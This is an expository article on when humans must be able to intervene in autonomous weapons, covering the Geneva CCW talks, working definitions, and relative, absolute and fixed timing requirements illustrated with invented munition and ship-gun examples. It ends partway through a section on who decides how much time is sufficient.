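# When humans must be able to intervene in autonomous weapons: relative and absolute timing requirements

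## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator carrying out those tasks. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014. They now broadly agree that people must keep some form of control over them, but disagree about when people must be able to exercise it. Some governments and campaign groups want a person to be able to judge, stop or redirect the weapon at every moment of its operation. Others would ask only for as much time and speed as the situation allows, or would accept careful choices before launch as enough. Some rules for other weapons, including mines, instead set a fixed number of hours or days.

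### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines "autonomous weapon", so militaries and scholars use working definitions. The US Department of Defense definition, quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), covers systems that choose and attack targets by themselves after activation, with no further action by an operator. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper on human control by the German parliament's research service, describes a similar prevailing view, in which the activated system searches for, recognizes, selects, tracks and attacks targets without a human steering or confirming each attack.

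In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. Its *Rolling text* (2025), in the draft of 18 December, provisionally defines such a system as a "functionally integrated" set of components, including at least one weapon, that can find, choose and attack a target while no human operator intervenes.

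A weapon is not excluded from the definition because an operator sets its target parameters beforehand. For example, a commander may send a drone to look for armoured vehicles in a certain valley, and the drone is still autonomous if it finds and attacks the particular vehicles by itself. Despite the word "lethal", a system still counts if its users could employ it merely to injure people or wreck equipment.

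A warship's close-in defence gun is an older example. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer works out where to aim, and in automatic mode the gun fires without waiting for a person. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organization PAX, explains why older defensive systems like this cause comparatively little worry. The user is in the same place as the weapon, notices when the surroundings change, and can adapt the system or switch it off. The targets, such as projectiles in the sky, are also simple. A newer example is the "Bullfrog", which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. Jurist describes it as a system that tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically. Whether it meets the GGE's definition depends on whether it can also fire without a person's approval.

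A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. The autonomous version selects the target itself, possibly far from whoever launched it, over ground where civilians come and go, and with a radio link that may fail. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* discusses a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers once, in mid-2024. The account came from the head of a Ukrainian drone company.

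Artificial intelligence alone does not make a weapon autonomous. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that points out notable objects to an operator but cannot respond to them.

The GGE changed its definition again in the final version of September 2026, replacing "functionally integrated" with components "operating together". The definition covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without an operator intervening. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September (produced by speech-recognition software and not an official record), the Chair explained that a system's capability determines whether it is covered, whatever purpose its designers intended. On that reading, a gun with both a manual and an automatic mode counts as autonomous even when its crew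 approves every shot. The Chair also said that a weapon stays within the definition if personnel give it a category of target and leave it to pick objects within that category, and distinguished this from cases where personnel have identified a particular formation themselves.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the new wording is as harmless as the Chair suggested. He gives the example of a military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, and the old phrase excluded such equipment. Under the new one, a network of sensors, computers and launchers might count as a single weapon, even if its parts change with the circumstances. This would complicate any rule about stopping a weapon, because it may be unclear which part of the network a person must be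 able to stop.

### Four things a person might do, and two ways to keep control

"Human control" covers at least four acts, and a timing rule can apply to any of them. Suppose a crew sends an autonomous loitering munition against artillery in a valley, and a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the guns. The crew *judges* whether the guns are a lawful target and whether the danger to the passengers is too great. It *monitors* the attack by watching the video feed, which is how it learns about the bus. The crew can *intervene* by acting on the munition in flight, for instance by calling off the dive or sending it to another area, after which the munition may carry on with its mission. The crew can also *deactivate* the munition, which ends its ability to attack.

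These acts can happen at quite different times. The crew can judge before launch, but nobody knows about the bus then. Monitoring requires a working link and someone's continuous attention, and changes nothing unless someone then acts. An intervention is useless if it comes even a second after impact. Deactivation may not need a person at the time if engineers have built in a timer or a self-destruct mechanism. A government can therefore consistently support strict timing for one act and loose timing for another, and a phrase like "human control" with a time attached is hard to interpret until somebody says which act it covers.

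The GGE also had to decide whether a person must exercise control while the weapon is operating. *Direct control* means that a person can act on the weapon during its operation. *Indirect control* means that designers build limits into the weapon, or commanders set them before its use: which types of target it may attack, for how long, over what area and how many times. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair asked delegations in 2025 whether, in certain systems or situations, people could exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

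In 2026 the GGE recognized both. At a preparatory meeting the week after the GGE finished, Italy welcomed the fact that humans may exercise control "directly or indirectly" (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Türkiye's delegate had already told the GGE that nothing in the text should require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

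An older vocabulary describes the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation, and any control is indirect. A weapon that needs approval for each attack falls outside the GGE's definition, so the dispute is mostly about the other two arrangements.

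The loop terms are useful, but they don't specify how long a person has to intervene. Someone "on the loop" may have a few seconds to call off a ship's gun but many minutes to call off a slow drone, and so may have time to think only when supervising the drone.

### The law of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties fight armed conflicts, whatever technology they use. Three of its rules come up often in the Geneva talks.

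- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, and must spare civilians unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to keep harm to civilians and civilian objects to a minimum.

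In a talk summarized in *Autonomous Deadly Weapons*, Mitt Regan argues that autonomous weapons strain all three because AI systems cannot assess context or interpret what people intend. Someone holding a rifle may be a fighter, a hunter or a soldier trying to surrender. Proportionality is harder still because it requires comparing unlike things, and both can change while the weapon is in the air.

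The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft takes the usual legal position on who must make these assessments: IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and machines have no obligations under it. The draft bans the use of LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as IHL requires. It also requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use of the weapon complies with the law, a phrase that leaves open when people must be able to intervene.

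The Bundestag paper accepts that commanders can do some of the weighing before they use force, but it raises legal and ethical doubts about letting a machine make the decisions that must be made in the concrete situation. How much of an attack falls into each group depends on the place and the target. There is little to weigh on the spot when the target is a missile over open sea, but there may be a great deal when it is a vehicle in a town. Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that these systems can be faster and more precise than people and make fewer human errors. If they are right, making a weapon wait for a human could in some cases lead to civilian deaths. Nobody can settle that question in general, which is one reason many governments resist a single timing rule for every weapon.

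### The CCW, its consensus rule and the mandate

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that states may consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties add protocols on particular weapons, and an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) could become another protocol. The convention has 128 parties, including the major military powers.

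The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a proposal fails if any one of them formally objects. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on new rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the membership, but they still could not start negotiations over the objection of a few. The consensus rule also gives parties leverage over procedure. When the last GGE session opened, Russia agreed to the rules of procedure on the condition that its agreement would lapse if non-governmental groups accused states or politicized the work, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

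Campaigners call this "minority rule" (Varella, 2024, *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*). Governments that defend the forum, including India and Japan, value it because the major military powers take part. A treaty without those powers might be stricter on paper but leave out the states most likely to build the weapons. But the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned that if the talks deadlock, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

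In November 2023, the parties gave the GGE a mandate to draft the elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. An "instrument" here is any formal text that states might adopt. So delegations drafted the contents before anyone had decided whether the result would be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something weaker. They had debated that choice for years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists four options from the 2018 session, ranging from a binding treaty to the view that no further legal measures are needed.

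This let opponents of a treaty help write the text, but it also made the text harder to interpret, because delegates could accept the same sentence for opposite reasons. Austria wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, and that even the word "must" only restated duties a state already had. So when a draft requires that people be able to act in "sufficient time", its supporters may disagree about how much time that means and whether the sentence binds anyone.

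### From the first meetings to the night of 4 September 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | CCW parties agree to hold informal expert meetings on LAWS |
| 2014 to 2016 | Experts meet informally once a year |
| December 2016 | The parties establish the GGE, which first meets in November 2017 |
| 2019 | The parties endorse the GGE's guiding principles |
| November 2023 | The parties give the GGE its mandate to draft elements |
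| 2024 | The Chair introduces the rolling text, his series of successive drafts |
| 18 December 2025 | The Chair's team issues the draft whose definition appears above |
| 5 June 2026 | The Chair circulates the last full rolling text |
| 7 July 2026 | The Chair circulates a draft final report that incorporates it |
| 4 September 2026 | The GGE adopts its final report |

The eleven guiding principles were short and general. In 2019 the parties agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). According to Digital Watch, the GGE added in its report that year that people can exercise this responsibility in various ways across a weapon's life cycle. This outlined the later idea of indirect control. The group could not agree on substantive conclusions in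 its 2020 and 2021 rounds, and its 2022 report was brief, but in 2023 it concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

Work on a single text began in 2024. The GGE held ten days of formal meetings a year for three years, with informal consultations in between. It treated every agreed paragraph as provisional until the whole package was agreed, which allowed late changes. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and certain other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version no longer referred to ethical considerations, design and development, or predictability and reliability. In the last week there was also a dispute over whether control must last "throughout the operation" of a weapon.

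The text was still unfinished on the afternoon of Friday 4 September, so the Chair proposed to "stop the clock" and called delegates back for 7.30 that evening. Stopping the clock lets a meeting run past its deadline while formally remaining on its last day. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, though its official record dates the adoption to the 4th. The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue. In November the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

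## What makes a timing requirement relative, absolute or fixed

The phrases that delegations argued over in Geneva, such as "timely" and "throughout the operation", set different requirements, and a weapon can meet one but not another. Timing is also separate from how much control people have. Reaching Critical Will recorded that when the Chair consulted delegations in 2025, he asked what should decide the "amount and timing" of control.

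### Three definitions

A *relative* timing requirement compares two quantities. The *time available* runs from the first sign that a person should intervene to the *point of no return*, after which nobody can stop the attack. The *time needed* is how long the person and the system together take to notice the sign, understand it, decide, send a command and carry it out. A weapon meets the requirement when

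time available ≥ time needed.

"Sufficient time" is the plainest wording for a relative requirement. "Timely" usually works the same way, since a command is timely if it takes effect before the harm it was meant to prevent. "Sufficient" sets only a minimum, so an operator with half a second to spare has sufficient time. The British disarmament group Article 36 makes the same point about "sufficient" human control, a term it thinks implies a minimal requirement.

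Safety engineers outside the military also compare the time a task takes with the time available. The US nuclear regulator funded research into the probability that an operator will not finish a task before something bad happens. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, applies the idea to weapons. It describes a means of intervening as meaningful only if the operator has enough time to understand the incoming information and decide.

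An *absolute* timing requirement holds at every moment of a stated period. For stopping a weapon, it means that someone can send a stop command at any moment from activation to the end of the operation, and the weapon will obey. Such requirements typically use the words "at all times" or "always". In September 2026, Austria's delegate said that humans "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition does not refer to how fast people think. To check whether the requirement is met, an inspector would examine the radio link, the switch and the weapon's response, and confirm that someone is at the controls.

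No weapon could meet an absolute rule taken literally. Finland's delegate told the GGE that every weapon system has a point of no return beyond which nobody can abort an attack (United Nations transcript of the September session). A workable rule therefore has to stop applying at that point, and the examples below assume that it does. But if the rule stops there, a munition that nobody can recall from the moment of launch passes trivially, because there is no period in which to test it. Anyone drafting an absolute rule would also have to say how late the point of no return must come.

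A *fixed time limit* is a number that caps how long a weapon may stay active, as some rules on mines do in hours or days, or sets a minimum delay before an attack. The GGE's text contains no such figures. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, pointed out in the September debate that the draft measures set no maximum duration or area. A cap is easy to check, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the weapon before time runs out. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, said that limits in time and space may help a commander mitigate problems but do not in themselves make the system more predictable.

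### Two munitions

The relative and absolute requirements are independent, which a pair of examples can show. All the figures in them are invented.

Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to stop an attack: 2 to notice an alert, 3 to understand the picture on the screen, 2 to decide, and 1 for the command to reach the munition and take effect. One munition flies for 40 minutes with a live radio link the whole way. It selects a vehicle, alerts the operator, and 4 seconds later begins a dive it cannot pull out of.

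The link never dropped, so a command would have worked until the last second or so before the dive, when the transmission delay would have made it too late. Apart from that delay, the munition meets an "at all times" rule. But it badly fails a "sufficient time" rule, because the operator has only just begun to make sense of the picture when the dive starts.

The second munition also flies for 40 minutes, but hills block its link for 20 of them. Its software does not let it strike until the link is back and it has held the target in view for 60 seconds. The operator needs 8 seconds and has 60, so the munition meets "sufficient time". It fails "at all times" because no command could have reached it for 20 minutes.

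If the purpose of control is to let a person judge the target, the second munition is better. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) concludes that when a badly designed system leaves its user too little time and awareness to intervene, the human never was in control. Its example is a car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation back to the driver on a highway. In the Chair's consultations, Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that absolute human control is not required, and said that the worth of a "kill switch" depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

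The first munition still has an advantage, because the second is safe during its 20 silent minutes only if its own software works. If a fault makes it register a live link when there is none, it may attack when nobody can call it back. An absolute rule guards against such faults because it does not rely on the weapon to detect when it should wait for a person. A government worried about both dangers could impose both requirements, which a munition with a continuous link and a 60-second hold would meet.

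A requirement for "sufficient time" also has a problem in the last moments of an attack. Suppose a bus pulls up beside the second munition's target with 3 of the 60 seconds left. This is the first sign of danger to the passengers, and the operator needs 8 seconds to act. A longer hold would not help, because a bus could still arrive at the end of it. But if the first munition's operator sees a bus near the vehicle a minute before the munition selects the vehicle, the operator has 64 seconds, which is plenty of time to act. A relative rule therefore needs to specify which sign starts the clock. If the clock starts when the munition selects a target, the rule can guarantee time to judge the target as it appears then, but not time to respond to later changes.

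The figure of 8 seconds also leaves out variation among operators. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on nuclear plant crews, explains that analysts typically reduce the time required to a single number, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, and that this can mask the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions. If the average operator needs 8 seconds but a tired one needs 13, a 10-second window is long enough for the average operator but too short for the tired one. A treaty that requires "sufficient time" without specifying for whom lets each military decide which operator to base the requirement on.

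### One gun and three missiles

In the two munition examples, the operator had one target to think about. A ship's gun might detect an incoming missile and hold its fire until the last useful moment, 15 seconds later. The operator needs 8 seconds to check that the object is a missile and to stop the gun if it isn't. With one missile, the operator has 7 seconds to spare.

In the second attack, three objects appear at once, with the same operator on duty. Checking all three takes 24 seconds. The operator finishes the first check after 8 seconds and would finish the second after 16, one second too late. The gun is the same and its stop switch works throughout, so it meets the "at all times" requirement in both attacks, but it meets the "sufficient time" requirement only in the first.

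A second operator would not solve this, because one of the two would still have two objects to check. The ship needs three operators, or one who can check each object in 5 seconds. The operator could also treat the whole attack as a single decision and shut the gun down within 8 seconds, but this would leave the ship undefended against any of the three objects that were real. The time needed depends on what the person is supposed to judge, which a rule about time alone does not specify.

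A fixed minimum would miss the problem. Suppose a treaty required at least 10 seconds between detecting a target and firing on it. The gun would pass in both attacks:

| Invented case | Time available | Time needed | "Sufficient time" | "At all times" | At least 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition with a continuous link | 4 seconds | 8 seconds | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Munition with a 20-minute gap | 60 seconds | 8 seconds | Passes | Fails | Passes |
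| Gun, one missile | 15 seconds | 8 seconds | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gun, three missiles | 15 seconds | 24 seconds | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Waiting for the operator also leaves the ship less time to defend itself. A gun that waits 8 seconds for a person has 7 left to shoot, and less chance of a second attempt if it misses. *Meaningful Human Command* says militaries need to balance the time an operator requires against the military advantage of acting. Engineers of civilian machines face a related problem. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that in fast systems such as autonomous vehicles, the window for intervention is often a few seconds or even milliseconds, and that asking people to take over too often tires them and makes the work inefficient.

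In the September debate, Singapore cited air defence when it objected to a proposed phrase about giving effect to human judgement "throughout the operation". Its delegate argued that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully (United Nations transcript). This argument is mainly about the time available. The gun crew in the example can press the switch at any moment, but three missiles leave them no time to work out whether they should. Whether Singapore's example counts against an absolute rule therefore depends on whether "capacity" means a working switch or a person who can use it well.

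### Being able to intervene and intervening

All of the tests above are about whether a person *could* stop the weapon. A rule can instead require that somebody actually watches, judges or steps in. In 2016 Article 36 listed both among the elements of human control: "timely human judgement and action", which requires people to do something, and "a potential for timely intervention", which requires only that they be able to intervene.

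A crew can have the capacity to intervene without using it. For example, it may have a perfect link to its munition and a minute to act, but be looking at another screen when the bus arrives. A conscientious crew may also lack the capacity because the link is down. Pakistan's delegate drew this distinction in September, describing care as a standard of conduct and capacity as an ability to act. If a rule required only care, a diligent commander would satisfy it whatever the weapon was capable of.

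The ICRC and the United States also disagreed about the word "can". The ICRC noted that two of the GGE's draft measures, on limiting a weapon's effects and on deactivating it, already used "can", so users had to be able to do these things but not necessarily do them. It gave this as a reason not to weaken the measures further. The United States thought "can" was too weak for the measure on effects, because people must actually limit harm as the rules on attack require, and being able to limit it is not enough to comply with the law. The US position on this word was more demanding than the ICRC's, although the United States wanted looser language on deactivation.

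The difference matters most for weapons that attack unless someone objects. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a "Weapon B" whose operator helps frame the initial selection of targets and may override the machine's later choice of a particular target, but has very little time to do so. It asks whether a human really controls such a weapon, and what would make her *actually* able to use her veto. If the operator freezes or looks away, Weapon B attacks, whereas a weapon that needs approval would not. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by a committee of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, objects to the veto arrangement partly for this reason, and considers that it undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

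The effect of adding "at all times" therefore depends heavily on the verb. Having the capacity to stop the weapon at all times requires a switch that always works, while exercising control at all times would require a person to supervise or steer without a break. Delegates usually mean the latter by "constant direct human control". Norway supported wording about a capacity that lasts through the operation and denied that it implied constant direct control. It read the wording to mean that if the law calls for a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

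### "Must", "should" and the period covered

A strictly worded timing rule may still be optional. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS introduced its list of control measures with "should", which states a recommendation, rather than "must", which states a requirement. Bangladesh complained in September that other introductory wording, such as "include inter alia", risked turning essential safeguards into options. Israel wanted even more permissive wording, under which measures "can include, where appropriate" the items listed. Australia would not accept wording that made the measures compulsory in all circumstances. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but suggested that, if delegations couldn't agree on one, they should at least not make the list optional.

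Even a requirement that uses "must" is not binding if the document has no legal force. The November Review Conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes that instrument as having no settled legal status. A modest demand for "sufficient time" in a binding protocol could constrain a military more than a demand for control "at all times" in a non-binding declaration.

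Finally, a rule has to cover some period. The first munition's attack lasts a few seconds from the selection of the target, its operation lasts 40 minutes, and its life cycle, which includes design, testing, purchase, storage and use, may last decades. A longer period often makes a rule less strict, because "control" takes on a broader meaning. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) used the word "must" when it called for people to keep control of lethal weapons throughout the life cycle. This cannot mean that someone is always ready to send a stop command, since a weapon that is still being designed has no attack to stop. The same passage allows for several levels of control.

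Governments have disagreed about life-cycle wording. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, a commentary from the US military academy at West Point, reports that several delegations wanted human judgement and control at every stage of the life cycle and that the United States consistently opposed such wording. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists measures for controlling a weapon in use separately from life-cycle requirements such as testing in realistic and variable environments, though it considers this testing essential for meaningful control.

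The phrase "at all times" can also apply to responsibility rather than to the ability to stop the weapon. In the December draft, states and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions. The commander who launched the second munition is therefore responsible for it even during the 20 minutes when nobody can reach it, and this wording doesn't require a communications link.

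The same draft's deactivation clause combines most of these choices. States "should" ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", or that they have a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves, or both. "Should" makes the clause a recommendation, "can" makes it about a capacity, and "timely" makes the timing relative. A built-in mechanism would satisfy the clause without any person being involved at the time, and the clause names no period. If the clause instead required that people be able to deactivate the weapon at all times during its operation, it would rule out the munition that gives its operator a minute to decide and permit the one that gives 4 seconds.

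## "Sufficient time" to judge and intervene

The demand that people have enough time to think before a weapon attacks is as old as the Geneva talks. ICRAC (2014), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, put it to governments on 14 May 2014, the second day of their first expert meeting. It named three "minimum necessary conditions" for meaningful human control:

1. A commander or operator has "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and can react to anything that has changed since the planning of the attack.
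2. That person takes an active mental part in the attack and has "sufficient time for deliberation" on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm might follow.
3. There is "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack".

Only the condition on deliberation gives the person time. The condition on aborting is about the speed of the equipment.

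Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur whose 2013 report started the UN debate, made a milder version of the point. In a passage quoted in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Heyns objected that delegating the decision to kill "precludes a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". He conceded in the last few words that in some attacks nobody has time to deliberate. ICRAC's three conditions contain no such exception, although elsewhere in the same statement the committee allowed one for certain defensive weapons.

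### "Timely" in 2016

Two briefing papers for the April 2016 expert meeting referred to "timely" control instead. In one, Article 36 called for timely human "judgement and action" and a potential for timely intervention. The other, a companion paper by Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, and the political scientist Heather Roff, uses almost the same phrase but without the word "judgement".

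Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that "timely" could mean anything "from picoseconds to hours or days", depending on the technology, the context and who is accountable. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, so they cannot have meant that a person always deliberates. For systems that work faster than people, they would accept timely intervention by "another system, process, or human". If no person had time to think about an attack, an automatic cut-off could therefore still satisfy their wording on intervention, but it would not satisfy ICRAC's.

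Article 36 also pointed out in the 2016 papers that information about the surroundings becomes less accurate as it ages, so a person should judge and activate the weapon while the information is still good. This is closer to a maximum delay between looking and attacking, whereas ICRAC wanted a minimum amount of thinking time. A commander who spends two hours studying photographs of a valley has had ample time to deliberate, but the photographs are now at least two hours old. For weapons that operate for longer, Article 36 thought that some capacity for timely intervention, such as stopping the weapon, "may be necessary". The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* likewise lists "enough time to intervene" among the things a supervisor needs.

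### The campaign's treaty proposals

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, combined both ideas in a treaty outline of November 2019. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School wrote it with her students. Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) divides meaningful human control into components, and time comes up in four of them:

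| Component | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| "Sufficient time for deliberation" | The operator's decision |
| Ability to intervene after activation | A feature of the weapon |
| Limit on the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force | How old the judgement may be |
| Limit on the duration of operation | How long the weapon may run |

The campaign wrote in its outline that each of these components can strengthen control but none is enough by itself. It left open which of them, including "sufficient time", a treaty should make compulsory, and said that further analysis could help determine this.

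A few months later, in a set of questions and answers also titled *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2020) explained that operators need time to make decisions that satisfy distinction and proportionality. They need the ability to intervene so that they can redirect or abort an attack if civilians have entered the area or combatants have surrendered.

In October 2020, Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* looked for precedents for the components in existing treaties and published AI principles. It found plenty of support in the AI principles for letting people understand a system and intervene in it. It repeated the call for sufficient time to deliberate but cited no precedent for requiring it.

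Stop Killer Robots' April 2025 policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), has a different emphasis. It calls for bans on weapons that target people and on weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. For all other autonomous weapons, it calls for rules that include "sufficiently understanding systems and limiting area and duration of their use". "Sufficiently" here refers to the user's knowledge. In September 2025 the campaign asked delegates in Geneva to keep the draft's limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and regretted the removal of a general prohibition on using systems without meaningful human control. Roos Boer of the Dutch group PAX delivered the statement, which appears in PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025).

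In May 2025, Human Rights Watch said that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it. It added that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It gave the example of proportionality, which a person has to assess in surroundings that change quickly.

In 2026 both organizations mostly defended the draft against cuts. In January Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. In March Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to keep every element of the text that helps ensure such control, and in August it asked them to make only changes that strengthen the text (Stop Killer Robots, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026).

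On 1 September Docherty told the GGE which parts of its paragraph on control mattered most to Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists these as oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, a rule that only a human may change the targets or mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. None of them guarantees an operator time to think. Docherty named other gaps that Human Rights Watch wanted to fill, including the lack of a ban on systems that target people, and said that those changes could wait for negotiations. Deliberation time may be missing from the list for the same reason, but Human Rights Watch did not say so.

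The concern persisted in June 2026, when the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) complained that "automation bias and time pressure" undermine accountable decisions even where people nominally oversee a system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. The network was referring to AI software that advises people on military decisions, where a person may approve every strike and still be rushed.

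### Nigeria's "sufficient" control

In September 2026, Nigeria came close to the campaigners' wording. According to the United Nations transcript, it worried that the phrase "directly or indirectly" might permit nominal human involvement. It wanted the text to say that direct or indirect control must remain "sufficient" to enable informed human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL.

Nigeria applied the word to control and did not mention time. Its proposal would still affect timing if the informed judgement has to happen during the attack, but it would not limit the weapon's speed if a judgement before launch counts. Bangladesh leaned towards the stricter reading, saying that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural" and that judgement must stay meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied.

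### From the law to a demand for time

The case for "sufficient time" has a simple structure:

1. A lawful attack requires a person to judge the particular target in the circumstances of that attack.
2. Judging takes time.
3. The judgement protects nobody unless the person can act on it before the point of no return.
4. So the weapon must leave the person enough time to judge and to act.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 1. Article 36 defends it using the text of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks. The rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can only mean people. An object is a lawful target only if attacking it offers a military advantage at the time, so somebody has to assess the situation then. On this view, even a machine that recognizes tanks perfectly is carrying out a process, and the law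 requires a person to apply the rules.

Israel rejects the premise. In the September debate it objected to draft wording that might require a human determination "in each specific use", and said that IHL does not require one. It argued that people can exercise judgement through how they design a system, limit its operation and plan the mission. If Israel is right, the argument shows only that people must have sufficient time before launch. Nearly every weapon allows that, since a crew can often take as long as it likes to plan an attack.

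Norway took a position in between. It said that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because the duty to take constant care of civilians requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. This seems the most plausible of the three readings. It fits both a gun firing at missiles over open sea and a drone searching a town. It also makes the argument weaker than campaigners would like, because the conclusion then holds only for some weapons in some places.

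The time needed for judgement also depends on what counts as "an attack". Suppose an armed drone patrols a valley for an hour and strikes six vehicles. If the whole patrol is one attack, a commander could judge it by thinking carefully for ten minutes before take-off. If each strike is a separate attack, the law calls for six judgements, and the drone has to allow time for each. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects. But it fears that autonomous weapons will encourage militaries to stretch the term until a single judgement covers a whole operation, and it argues that a machine should not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Nigeria and Norway both wanted the GGE to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which Norway said would apply until "some kind of reauthorization". With a limit of one, the drone's operator would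 have to authorize each of the six strikes separately.

ICRAC supports premise 2 with psychology. Its guidelines on human control, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, distinguish fast automatic reasoning from slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning settles on one interpretation and suppresses doubt. Someone watching people load muckrakes onto a truck may at once "see" rifles, and a man firing at a wolf among his goats may look like a fighter. Deliberation can correct these mistakes, but it takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. A rushed operator may never start to deliberate, and so may do worse than an unhurried one who is interrupted halfway.

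ICRAC used this to grade ways of controlling a weapon. The ideal is a person who knows the target area, deliberates and can abort the attack. Choosing from targets suggested by a computer could be acceptable if the person really deliberates, but a ranked list is risky because people tend to choose the top target. The guidelines are not quite consistent, since they call full awareness and deliberation "the ideal" but later list them as necessary conditions.

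The same psychology also limits the argument, because ICRAC says that automatic reasoning serves people well in routine or practised tasks, such as riding a bicycle. If recognizing an incoming shell is routine for a trained crew, the time needed may be a second or two. The premises show that a person needs some time whenever there is something to judge, but not how much.

### Who decides how much is sufficient?

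Because the argument doesn't specify how many seconds are sufficient, the military that uses the weapon will in practice decide, and it can meet the standard without giving operators more time. Suppose operators need 8 seconds to examine a video image and a weapon allows them 5. The manufacturer could make the weapon wait longer, or it could replace the image with a red box marked "hostile" and an approval button. If operators then respond in 3 seconds, they have 2 seconds to spare but exercise less judgment than before.

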